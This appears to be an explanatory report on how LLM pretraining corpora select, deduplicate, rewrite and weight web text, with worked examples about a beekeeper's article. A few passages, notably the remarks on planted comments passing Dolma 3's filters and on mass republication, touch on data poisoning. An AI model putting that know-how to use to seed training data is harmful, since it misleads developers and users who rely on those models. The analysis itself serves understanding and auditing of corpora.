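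With these positive examples, a model with 7 billion weights scored 41.0 on CORE, an average over 22 tests in which 0 means guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 35.7 with Wikipedia as the positive examples and 37.5 with a mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages similar to the one used for GPT-3. Smaller models scored 27.5 with no classifier, 30.2 with the classifier, and 26.1 with pages chosen by PageRank instead. Being well linked may get a page crawled, but in this test it was a poor predictor of which pages were useful for training.

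A low score doesn't mean a text is bad. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that DCLM's negative examples include plenty of well-formed writing, because they are a sample of web pages that had already passed the fixed rules. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that such classifiers help mainly by discarding the worst text, and that the text they keep doesn't closely resemble the positive examples. In its tests, classifiers also picked up irrelevant features such as length. An article that isn't written as an answer to a question can therefore still score well, but it may score lower than one that is.

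The benchmark gains need careful interpretation, because many benchmarks also consist of questions and answers. *Gaperon* (2025) tested how highly four classifiers rank benchmark-like text within a large body of web pages, and concluded that the way builders train a classifier can strongly affect how much test material leaks into the corpus. DCLM's builders had checked for this problem by removing passages that overlapped with MMLU and retraining. The score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so copied test questions probably don't explain their results.

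In FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, quality instead means educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They asked it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and kept pages that it scored 3 or more. The smaller model agreed well with Llama on pages it hadn't seen (82% on F1, a measure that combines missed pages and false alarms), but this doesn't measure whether a teacher would agree with Llama.

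The threshold kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Training a model with 1.7 billion weights on the filtered text raised its score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%. The beekeeper's explanation of how a winter cluster keeps warm might well reach the threshold of 3, but her advert for surplus hives almost certainly wouldn't.

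In one Common Crawl archive, Su and colleagues found that only 10% of the documents rated highly by either the DCLM or the FineWeb-Edu classifier were rated highly by both. NVIDIA addressed this by combining the DCLM classifier with two others, each trained on educational ratings from a different language model. Each classifier ranks all documents and sorts them into twenty equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and a document's score is its highest group number. If the beekeeper's article gets 6, 18 and 9, its score is 18.

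Combined in this way, the three classifiers rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each alone. Models with 8 billion weights scored 59.0% on MMLU when the team trained them on the best part of Nemotron-CC, and 53.4% when it trained them on DCLM. But nearly half of that best part consisted of questions and answers written by a model, so the gain was not all due to the classifiers. When the team tested classifiers without this addition, the combination scored 56.4% and DCLM's classifier alone scored 56.0%, so the main benefit of combining them was more usable text.

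### Dolma 3's topic-by-topic selection

Dolma 3 ranks each document only against others on the same topic, so a recipe is not compared with a physics lesson, as it would be in a corpus with a single threshold. Its classifier was trained on DCLM's positive examples and two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat.

For each topic, Ettinger and colleagues used a curve to set how often training uses documents at each level of quality, instead of applying a fixed pass mark. The curve's average height has to match the amount of text they want on that topic. In one of their examples, the bottom 40% of documents go unused and the top 5% appear seven times.

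The quality cutoff can be much higher for a topic with a small allowance. Suppose the team wants half as many tokens on a topic as the pool contains, so the text on that topic is used 0.5 times on average. If the top 5% is used seven times, it takes up 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 of that average. The remaining 0.15 is enough to use the next 15% once, and the other 80% goes unused. These numbers are invented and the real curves are smoother, but the example shows why an article can be better than most others on its topic and still be left out of the corpus.

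The team set the allowances by training many small models on different mixtures. The resulting mixture strongly favoured science, mathematics, technology and software. It improved the models' predictions by an average of 0.056 bits per byte (a measure of how badly a model predicts correct answers) across 54 tests, although predictions got slightly worse on 13 of them. The training mixture used about a third of the web documents in the cleaned pool.

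| Corpus | What the classifier learned from | Share selected | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Instructions with answers, simple explanations | 10% of documents | CORE 27.5 to 30.2, against no classifier |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama's ratings of educational value | About 9% of tokens | MMLU 33% to 37%, against FineWeb |
| Dolma 3 | DCLM's examples plus chatbot conversations | About 33% of web documents | 0.056 bits per byte, from the choice of topics |
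| Nemotron-CC | DCLM's examples and two sets of educational ratings | 25% rated high | MMLU 59.0%, against 53.4% for DCLM |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each team started from a different pool and tested different models. Each team also chose what share of the text to keep. For a later stage of training, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used DCLM's classifier with a much lower threshold and kept about 66% of the candidate web text.

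Newer pipelines are moving away from a single quality cutoff. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a new classifier, trained on several hundred thousand labelled documents, that sorts text into twenty quality levels. These levels feed a curve like Dolma 3's, so the classifier has to rank mediocre pages correctly as well as separate the best from the worst. The company measured its progress against DCLM's fastText classifier, still a standard baseline.

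### Whose writing drops out

These classifiers give higher scores to text that explains something, reads like a textbook or answers a question. They are more likely to filter out other kinds of writing, which some groups of people produce more than others.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, studied this effect in an earlier filter, which OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They rebuilt the filter, training it on Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, were more likely to score highly.

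Subject and style explained part of the pattern. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher. Together, the features the team measured explained about a third of the variation in scores. The sample left out schools without a suitable website, which may well be the poorer ones.

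Some of these results may not apply to current classifiers. Forum answers and chatbot conversations are full of "I" and "you", so a classifier trained on them should be less likely to penalise a personal voice. Classifiers still favour certain subjects. Compared with FineWeb as a whole, FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics, and a smaller share on business, entertainment, travel and property.

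Quality filters also disadvantage text written in dialect. When Penedo and colleagues tested how well their models predicted text from various sources, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. The one trained on ordinary FineWeb did better on tweets in African American English and posts from a hundred Reddit communities. It also did better on 4chan and Gab, sites known for extremist posts, so the educational filter reduces the influence of both abusive and harmless informal writing. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora that evaluated 16 filters, likewise found that African American Language makes up a smaller share of C4 after filtering than before.

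Other researchers have examined different markers of identity. *AboutMe* (2024) uses site owners' descriptions of themselves to trace whose pages each filter removes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits how four filters treat 102,727 English documents, based on the gender and origin of the people mentioned in them. This is a separate problem from whose writing gets in, because filters could keep many pages by women and still remove pages about women.

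Both extraction and filtering can remove technical lists. jusText deletes tables, FineWeb drops pages made up mostly of short lines, and the Olmo team removed academic PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Fiction probably gets a low educational score, since most stories don't teach a school subject, and a page of clipped dialogue can also fail the short-line rule. Fiction may do better in a corpus like Dolma 3, which compares each document with others on its topic, if the corpus allots that topic a reasonable share.

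### When a model rewrites the page

A language model can also rewrite a text that has passed every filter before it is used for training. A model produced 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens by rewriting web pages. Su and colleagues built the dataset using an idea from Maini and colleagues, who had shown that a fairly small model could rephrase web text and that training on the rephrased text improved benchmark scores.

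If the beekeeper's article scores low, Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion weights, rewrites it in the style of Wikipedia. The model rewrites at most 512 tokens at a time, because it tended to oversimplify longer passages and leave out detail. Her article would need to be split into about four pieces. If the article scores high, the model may also produce a shorter version, a list of the facts in it, or a set of questions and answers. From a page about dental care, for example, it wrote a multiple-choice question on whether flossing prevents cavities, gum disease, both or neither, and supplied the answer.

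The instructions tell the model to preserve facts and concrete details such as numbers. Her figure for how much honey a colony needs should therefore survive, but her jokes and any remark that she isn't sure about the figure probably won't. Her name could easily disappear too. These losses matter more to people who, like Gwern, want models to absorb their values and preferences than to people who publish to pass on information. The original wording may still survive, because Nemotron-CC includes original documents as well as rewritten ones.

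Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. Su and colleagues say they didn't check the rewritten text for accuracy or faithfulness to the original. Rewriting the low-scoring pages raised the average benchmark score from 52.5% to 54.0%, but MMLU fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. The researchers suggest that errors added by the rewriting model may cause such drops.

Ettinger and colleagues tested the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC and kept only the questions and answers, because the other kinds they tested did worse than natural text. Olmo 3 trains on natural text in its main pretraining stage and adds rewritten text later, in midtraining. In midtraining, 5.9% of the tokens came from multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini had written from Reddit discussions of academic subjects. A Reddit post may therefore have contributed a question to the training data but none of its original sentences.

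### Form and topic, not truth

None of these filters checks claims against evidence. If the beekeeper's article gave a dangerous dose for a mite treatment but was clear and helpful in tone, it would score about the same as one with the correct dose. A classifier may reject some false text because it is also badly written or resembles spam, but it would reject true text with the same faults.

Gururangan and colleagues compared the GPT-3 filter's scores with ratings of how factual news sources are and with literary awards, and found that the scores matched neither. Current classifiers learned from different examples, which represent helpful or educational writing, and none of the four corpora adds a fact-checking step.

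Tests with unsuitable text give similar results. Graf and colleagues found that some of their simulated planted comments passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Zhang and colleagues tested pages of meaningless text from crawler traps like Nepenthes. DCLM's classifier rejected most of these pages, but it accepted them at about the same rate as ordinary English pages from the raw crawl.

Quality filters are unreliable even for openly offensive text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic text remained after several of them had run. A corpus builder who wants to exclude abuse needs a separate filter for it, and several corpora have one. A filter for false statements would be much harder to build, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

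## What repeated copies add after near-duplicate removal

If one page has only a small chance of reaching a corpus, publishing the same text in many places may improve the odds, but corpus builders try to remove copies. Copies are common on the web because sites mirror one another, reuse templates and quote at length. How many survive depends on what a pipeline counts as a copy and which documents it compares.

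### Three ways to find a copy

The simplest method is exact matching. Software runs each document through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short number, and keeps one document for each number. Identical texts always get the same number, but texts that differ by even a comma almost never do, so two copies of the beekeeper's article with different site names at the top don't match. *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline for Common Crawl, partly avoids this by hashing paragraphs instead of whole pages. Before hashing the paragraphs, it puts them in lower case, strips the punctuation and replaces every number in them with a placeholder. Repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a crawl.

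Repeated-passage removal finds long stretches of text that appear in more than one document, even if the documents otherwise differ. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) looks for exact repeats of at least 50 tokens and compares cutting the passage, ignoring it during training, and dropping documents that contain too much repeated text. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues marked repeats of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 English words, and kept at least one occurrence of each. If another blogger quotes four paragraphs of the beekeeper's article, Dolma 3 may contain the blogger's post without the quotation.

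MinHash finds documents whose whole texts are nearly the same. In FineWeb's version, software breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either one. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long, so the software estimates s from a small sample. It applies 112 hash functions to every sequence and keeps only the smallest result for each function, which leaves 112 numbers per document. For any one function, the smallest result across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences. Both documents have the same number for that function if the result comes from a sequence they share, which happens with probability s.

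The software then divides the 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. With b bands of r numbers each, the chance of a match is:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

At a similarity of 0.75, the chance that one band agrees is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. The chance that all 14 bands fail to agree is about 0.90^14, or 0.23, so the two documents match 77% of the time. RefinedWeb used 450 bands of 20, which takes much more computing but gives a sharper cutoff. The formula gives these chances for the two corpora:

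| Similarity | FineWeb | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.85 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Suppose a beekeeping club reprints the 1,200-word article under a 200-word introduction. The original has 1,196 five-word sequences and the reprint has 1,396. If no sequence occurs twice, s is 1,196/1,396, or 0.86, and FineWeb's method will almost certainly match them. If the club reprints only half the article and adds nothing, s is about 0.5 and the method will probably keep both versions.

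Near-duplicate removal doesn't always keep the original. Penedo and colleagues clustered documents connected through a chain of matches, even if some didn't match each other directly, and kept one document from each cluster at random. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled version. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a preference for curated sources over Common Crawl, and for newer documents over older ones. The club's reprint could therefore replace the beekeeper's own page, and if the club left her name off, the remaining text won't include it.

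Pipelines also differ in how strict they are. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses FineWeb's bands but removes a document only if the estimated similarity is at least 0.8. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) follows MinHash with a comparison of meaning, which can remove reworded texts as well as copied ones. The two steps together removed about 80% of the manufacturing pages it had taken from FineWeb.

### Within one crawl or across all of them

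Penedo and colleagues started with about 36 trillion tokens of filtered text from 96 Common Crawl archives. They first removed near-duplicates across all the archives, working from the newest to the oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of this text scored little better than one trained without any duplicate removal. They then removed near-duplicates within each archive separately, which is the method FineWeb uses. This left 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model matched one trained on RefinedWeb.

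To find out why the first method did so badly, the team looked at a 2013 archive that had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on text they had removed, after removing its internal duplicates. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text had more adverts, keyword lists and bad formatting, probably because good pages stay online for years and newer archives already contained most of those from 2013. The team suspects that duplicate removal helps mainly by eliminating clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about a hundred can do harm.

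As a result, a page that Common Crawl captured in 30 archives can appear in FineWeb 30 times. When Penedo and colleagues kept only one document per web address, they lost 71.5% of the tokens, so the full corpus held about three and a half times as much text as the reduced one. Some of the repeated captures were different versions of a changing page. The model trained on the reduced text scored worse, so the team left the repeats in. An essay that never changes probably has fewer copies than a busy home page, because the crawler returns to it less often.

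Other corpora contain many copies for a similar reason. Builders often divide a corpus into parts, called shards, and look for duplicates only within each one. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM built from a smaller pool of pages, and 83% of one built from a pool 20 times larger. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran MinHash across all of FineWeb-Edu. Their edition had 6.28 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion in the original release, and only 16% remained after deduplication.

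Wang and colleagues also worked out how many copies of a passage survive if software spreads them at random over N shards and deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. Out of C copies, the expected number left is C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). If the software instead keeps one copy in each shard that has any, the expected number is N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^C). With 100 shards, the results are:

| Copies at the start | One kept in the whole corpus | One kept per shard | All deleted where two meet |
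|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 63 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.04 |

Under the last rule, a passage with a thousand copies will probably lose all of them, while one with ten will keep most. Real shards aren't always random, and some pipelines, including Olmo 3's, keep at least one copy.

Extra copies also help if training uses only part of the corpus. In a random 5% sample of the documents, a text with one copy has a 5% chance of inclusion. A text with 20 copies has a 64% chance of appearing at least once, and it appears once on average.

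### Copies as a sign of quality

FineWeb's result suggests that pages with several copies tend to be better than pages with none. Some corpus builders now use this by removing duplicates across the whole corpus, recording how many copies each document had, and then repeating some documents during training. In TxT360, the corpus that *K2-V2* describes, a document with up to five copies appears three times, one with up to a hundred appears five times, one with up to a thousand appears eight times, and one with more appears ten times.

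Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a corpus of over a thousand languages other than English, argue that this scheme favors the wrong documents. In French, their filters removed an unusually large share both of documents with no copies and of those with the most copies. They therefore gave a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, a weight of 1 to sizes with above-average removal rates, and weights in between to the rest. This weighting generally improved their models. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives larger clusters more weight but caps the weight of very large ones, which are often spam or standard notices.

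In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce counted how many crawls a document appeared in and how many domains carried it, as signs of how long it had lasted and how widely it had spread. They used these counts as one of several measures of quality. They also kept several versions from each cluster, so that a document chosen for repetition could appear in varied wording. Ettinger and colleagues accepted that copies are a weak sign of quality, but they discarded the count and used their classifier's scores to choose which documents to repeat.

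Fang and colleagues tested whether the copies themselves help by training models with 7 billion weights on equal amounts of text from DCLM. Keeping the original pattern of copies gave a CORE score of 34.1, while removing duplicates across the corpus and then sampling gave 41.7. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates gave 45.8. Much-copied documents were better than average, but training on all their copies made the model worse.

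These counts can be manipulated. One owner who puts an essay on a hundred sites produces as many copies and domains as a hundred readers who each repost it on their own site. The number of crawls that include the essay is harder to inflate quickly, because the text has to stay online.

### What a model learns from repetition

A model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce it. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and calls the link between repetition and memorization their most widely confirmed result. Larger models need fewer repeats. Studies differ on how quickly the effect grows. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which memorization grew faster than the number of copies, and models seldom memorized passages with few copies. According to *Merlin* (2026), Carlini and colleagues instead found a log-linear relationship, in which going from 10 copies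 to 100 adds about as much memorization as going from 1 to 10. *Merlin* also cites a finding by Shilov and colleagues that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact ones, so reprints that escape duplicate removal still add to memorization.

Someone who publishes a fact usually wants models to use it, not just recite it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating the same text improved test scores up to about 20 exposures, after which they fell sharply. Paraphrases kept scores rising until about 40 exposures in models with at least 7 billion weights, but slightly hurt a model with 1 billion. The benefit of paraphrasing for learning single facts also depended on batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its weights. This may explain why paraphrasing helped in an earlier study with small batches but hurt in another with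 very large ones. Large developers generally pretrain with large batches, so the less favourable result may be more relevant to publishers.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared further training of finished models on repeated statements with further training on a mixture of restatements, questions and implications. The models trained on repeated statements gave fewer strictly correct answers to questions that required applying a fact or combining it with another. Their answers were often nearly correct, and lenient marking raised their accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points.

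The kind of variation also matters. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) taught models invented facts as plain statements, then tested whether they could produce those facts in a list, and none could. When the researchers wrote 5% of the facts in forms that request an answer and tested only other facts, the models got 38% right. With reworded statements in place of the requests, they got 0.3%. Real corpora already contain huge numbers of questions and answers, so a publisher probably doesn't need to supply a question for every fact.

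### What mass republication gains

Suppose an average page has a 5% chance of capture in any month. Over FineWeb's 96 archives, one page would leave about five copies. If 60 sites carried the same text and their chances were independent, the crawler would capture at least one of them in 95% of months. FineWeb keeps one copy from each archive, so it would hold about 91 copies. More sites could add only five more copies. The chances are never fully independent, so the real gain from using many sites would be smaller.

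In a corpus that removes duplicates across all archives, the same effort gains very little. A single page with a 5% monthly chance of capture would almost certainly be captured at least once over Olmo 3's 104 archives, again assuming independence. Exact copies on 60 sites would still be reduced to one document. Republication would help mainly if the original site blocked the crawler or the crawler never found the page. Near-copies might do slightly better, because Ettinger and colleagues ran MinHash separately on 32 shards, but the later removal of repeated passages would delete some of their shared text.

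When dataset builders weight documents by the number of copies, republishing a text can increase its weight, but additional copies add less and less. Under TxT360's scheme, going from 10 copies to 1,000 raises a document's weight from 5 to 8. In FineWeb2, the same increase could reduce the weight to 1. Outsiders rarely know which of these rules a commercial developer uses.

Publishing several articles that explain the same fact differently is safer than publishing copies of one article. MinHash will usually keep the varied articles, although deduplication that compares meaning might remove some. In most of these experiments, models could also use a fact more flexibly after training on it in varied forms.

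## Sources that training mixtures count more than once

Training can repeat a text even when the corpus holds only one copy of it. Developers give each source a mixture weight, which is the share of training tokens that comes from that source. An epoch is one complete pass through a source, and the number of passes follows from the weight:

passes = mixture weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

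The average number of times that training shows a document to the model is then:

exposure = copies kept × passes over its source

Suppose a training run uses a trillion tokens, and 5% of them come from a source that holds 10 billion. Training makes five passes over that source, so a document with two surviving copies appears ten times. If half the tokens come from a source that holds 2 trillion, training covers a quarter of it, so a document with one copy has a 25% chance of appearing.

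A large share therefore doesn't guarantee that a source is repeated. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a small research mixture in which Wikipedia supplies 6.0% of 60 billion tokens. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens, or about a fifth of one pass through the mixture.

A training mixture can repeat pages even when it makes less than one pass over each source. *OPEN-1B* (2026) makes 0.89 passes over every source and concludes that its model trains on no document twice. But two of its sources, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, come from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu can hold copies of the same page from several Common Crawl archives. The project relied on the original builders' duplicate removal, so its model may well have trained on some pages more than once.

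### From GPT-3's weights to Olmo 3's

OpenAI published the sampling weights for GPT-3's training datasets in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It sampled more often from the datasets it considered better, accepting a little overfitting (learning the training text too closely) in exchange for better training data.

| GPT-3 source | Mixture weight | Tokens available | Passes reported |
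|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |

With 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives most of the values in the last column, apart from rounding. WebText2 is an exception, since its size and weight give about 3.5 passes rather than the number listed.

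WebText2 consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a link needed at least 3 karma, Reddit's score based on votes. A few Reddit users' votes could therefore add a page to WebText2, and GPT-3 was trained on each WebText2 page more than six times as often, on average, as on each page of filtered Common Crawl. Neither Olmo 3's nor OPEN-1B's training data includes a source like this.

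For Olmo 3, dividing the tokens used by the tokens available gives the average number of passes:

| Olmo 3 source | Tokens available | Share of training tokens | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 8.14 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
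| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

These figures are for the smaller Olmo 3 model. The larger one stopped training early, so its figures are about 7% lower.

GPT-3's training made more than three passes over Wikipedia, but this mixture includes less than one. Ettinger and colleagues argue that a small source, even a valuable one, may have little effect among trillions of tokens and is better saved for midtraining. The source with the most passes consists of web pages that a classifier selected from Common Crawl because they teach mathematics, so a page can be included without an editor's or moderator's approval.

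The team chose these weights through the same kind of small-model experiments that set its topic allowances. Each model trained on only 3 billion tokens, and the team fitted a formula to the results to predict which mixture would score best on average. The weights depend heavily on the choice of tests. Optimizing for mathematics, code or general questions produced three different mixtures.

Small experiments can also mislead, because they repeat almost no text. If Wikipedia made up 10% of a 3-billion-token test, the model would see only 8% of Wikipedia. The same share of Olmo 3's full run would mean about 160 passes through it. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) studies this problem with mixtures of Wikipedia articles, medical papers and web pages. When web text was mixed with either of the other two sources, the paper's smaller model did best with 35% from that source. To give Wikipedia that share,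 Olmo 3 would have to repeat it more than 500 times.

Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source or topic more than roughly four to seven times, citing evidence that further repeats quickly lose value. Seven passes would have raised Wikipedia to only 0.44% of the training tokens.

### One paper against one web page

If an arXiv paper in the Olmo 3 corpus and the beekeeper's article each have one copy, the paper's average exposure is 2.4 and the article's is 0.55. The article would need between four and five surviving copies to match the paper.

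The gap is wider when measured before capture and filtering. If the article has a 50% chance of being captured and a 20% chance of surviving cleaning, as in the earlier invented example, its expected exposure falls to 0.055, and the paper's is about 43 times higher.

But 0.55 is an average, and individual pages vary widely. Olmo 3's quality curves exclude articles that rank too low for their topic, but training may use an article in the top 5% up to seven times, which is more often than it uses the paper. The open web can therefore be the better route for an excellent explanatory page.

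Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3's cleaned pool. Its share of the training mixture is about 0.11%. Even with the 0.13% chance of inclusion that they estimate for planted comments, a campaign across the whole crawl could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains.

In GPT-3's training mixture, one Wikipedia article counted almost eight times as much as one filtered web page, but all of Wikipedia made up only 3% of the mixture. A source that training repeats many times helps a model learn a particular fact, but changing how models discuss a whole subject probably takes volume. Most of that volume comes from ordinary web pages, which supplied about 1,800 times as many tokens as Wikipedia in Olmo 3.

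### The smaller mixture used late in training

Many developers finish training on a smaller mixture of text they consider better. They usually lower the learning rate during this stage, which reduces how far each example moves the model's weights. Ettinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

Olmo 3's midtraining used only 1.7% as many tokens as its pretraining, but it raised the smaller model's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, from 62.3 to 66.9. Much of the midtraining text was machine-written practice material for mathematics and code, so these gains don't mean that a single essay included late in training would have a similar effect.

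Machine-written material made up about 58% of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture. It included 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model had written from Wikipedia passages, more than the 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in pretraining. Facts that an editor adds to Wikipedia may therefore reach Olmo 3 a second time in these questions and answers.

Few ordinary web pages were used again in midtraining. The team drew 22.4 billion tokens from a pool of 1.32 trillion tokens of high-scoring Common Crawl text, so a page in that pool had less than a 2% chance of being included. The Allen Institute also ran a separate crawl between September 2024 and June 2025, starting from hand-made lists of scientific, educational and general sites that staff considered valuable. Only the top 2.83% of what it collected passed the quality threshold, but training used about 96% of that text.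 A page from this crawl that passed the threshold was therefore more than fifty times as likely to appear in midtraining as a high-scoring page from Common Crawl.

An earlier model in the series repeated curated sources late in training. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the 100-billion-token version of the final mixture contains two copies of a set of questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of expert forums. The 300-billion-token version contains four copies of that set and four of Wikipedia. The number of repeats therefore depends partly on how long the developer wants this final stage to be.

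Auditors can seldom look up these numbers for commercial models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), however, lists every source's size, passes and resulting tokens for each of three training phases. It includes sources that the team considered and rejected, showing zero passes for them. The source sizes are approximate because they come from the datasets' own descriptions.

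### Who decides what these sources admit

Volunteer editors decide what stays in Wikipedia. Under its notability guideline, a subject generally needs significant coverage in reliable, independent sources to get its own article. A separate policy bars original research, so an essayist can't use an article to publish a new argument. The conflict-of-interest guideline strongly discourages people from editing articles about themselves or their employers and asks them to propose changes on the discussion page instead. Paid editors must disclose who pays them. The beekeeper can improve the article on wintering bees by citing published research, but other editors may well remove a link to her own blog.

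Corpus builders add few checks of their own to Wikipedia's text. Olmo 3 took its copy of Wikipedia from *Dolma* (2024), an earlier corpus from the same institute, and dropped only pages of 25 words or fewer. That copy dates from March 2023 and covers the English and Simple English editions. Corpus builders rely on Wikipedia's editors instead, so they have reason to care about edits timed to its snapshots, links to the Pravda network, and small-language editions with few editors.

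**arXiv.** Researchers post papers on arXiv before or after peer review. New authors generally need an endorsement. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is scholarly and in the right category but don't referee it. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. An essay about how AI should behave is therefore harder to place there than a report of an experiment.

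Olmo 3's arXiv collection ends in April 2023. Ettinger and colleagues included it mainly because it preserves LaTeX, the notation authors use for formulas, so that the model could learn to write mathematics correctly.

**PDFs.** Newer papers could enter Olmo 3 through the Allen Institute's PDF crawler, which ran until December 2024. It started from academic sites and paper repositories, obeyed robots.txt and didn't bypass paywalls. It collected 238 million different PDFs, of which 108 million passed language, spam, duplicate, privacy and formatting checks. The privacy check depended partly on whether a document was intended for the public, so a conference paper could name its authors' employers, but the check was meant to remove a bank statement with the same details.

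Academic PDFs made up about 1% of the documents in the cleaned pool but more than 10% of its tokens, because they are long. The team used some of them again in midtraining and in the last stage, where long PDFs were used to teach the model to handle long documents. A researcher can get a paper into this source by posting a readable copy on a university page that allows crawlers.

**Code.** Anyone can publish a repository on GitHub, but dataset builders decide which files to include. *OPEN-1B* accepts only files of up to 1 MB with permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. A public repository without such a licence may not qualify, so adding one can help an owner get their code included. Olmo 3's code source also selects for educational value. It includes Markdown files, a simple format for written documents, so explanatory prose can enter alongside programs, although the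 final mixture favoured Python over Markdown.

Licences also affect rewritten text. Ettinger and colleagues found two useful mathematics datasets that Meta's Llama models had rewritten from web pages. Llama's licence would require a model trained on them to have "Llama" in its name, so the team redid the rewriting with a different model.

**Question-and-answer forums.** Members write the text, and volunteer moderators remove what breaks the rules. Votes can also affect which text enters a dataset, as they did for WebText2. Reddit supplied 11.9% of the small mixture in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, while Olmo 3 used selected Reddit discussions only as raw material for multiple-choice questions. The honest way to add text to these forums is to answer real questions under each community's rules, which often restrict self-promotion.

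Books have become less prominent in the open mixtures described here. GPT-3's two book collections supplied about 16% of its training tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind gave books a weight of about 28.5% in Gopher's mixture, after tests in which more books helped a model predict the last word of a passage. According to the same paper, DeepMind set Wikipedia's weight at 2% so that training would cover all of it. *Dolma* included public-domain books, a category that excludes most living authors, and Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has no separate book source.

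Commercial developers have other ways to get books. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a US judge described in June 2025 how the company had bought and scanned printed books, and ruled that training on the purchased copies was fair use. A book in print may therefore be in a corpus even if its author put none of it online.

**Government documents.** None of the mixtures above with published weights lists government documents as a separate source. An official report usually has to enter as a web page or a PDF, and the agency decides what to publish. Members of the public can contribute by answering a consultation if the agency posts the responses. Those responses go through the same filters as other pages.

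### What licensing agreements change

Wikipedia's text is free to reuse under an open licence, but Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, sells faster and more convenient access to it. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the service's customers. The service may bring new edits to these companies sooner, but volunteer editors decide what the articles contain.

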